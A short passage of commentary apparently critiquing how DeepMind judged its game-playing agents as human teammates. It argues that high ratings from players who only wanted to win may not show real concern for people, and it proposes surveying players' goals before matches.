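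This is a good defence of DeepMind's agents as teammates. Their human partners were strangers in five-minute matches, and many of them probably wanted little more than to win. An agent on such a team can be cooperative without having any concern for people. The defence works less well for the Honor of Kings players, who voted for their own MVP score more often than for victory. They had all played for more than three years, so another win may have mattered less to them than to people who had just learned DeepMind's game.

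DeepMind could have asked players before each match what they hoped to do, to find out how many of them this defence covers. High ratings from players who just wanted to win would be consistent with an objective that rewards only winning. DeepMind could also have checked whether players hoping for their first capture rated the agent lower when it kept reaching the flag before them.
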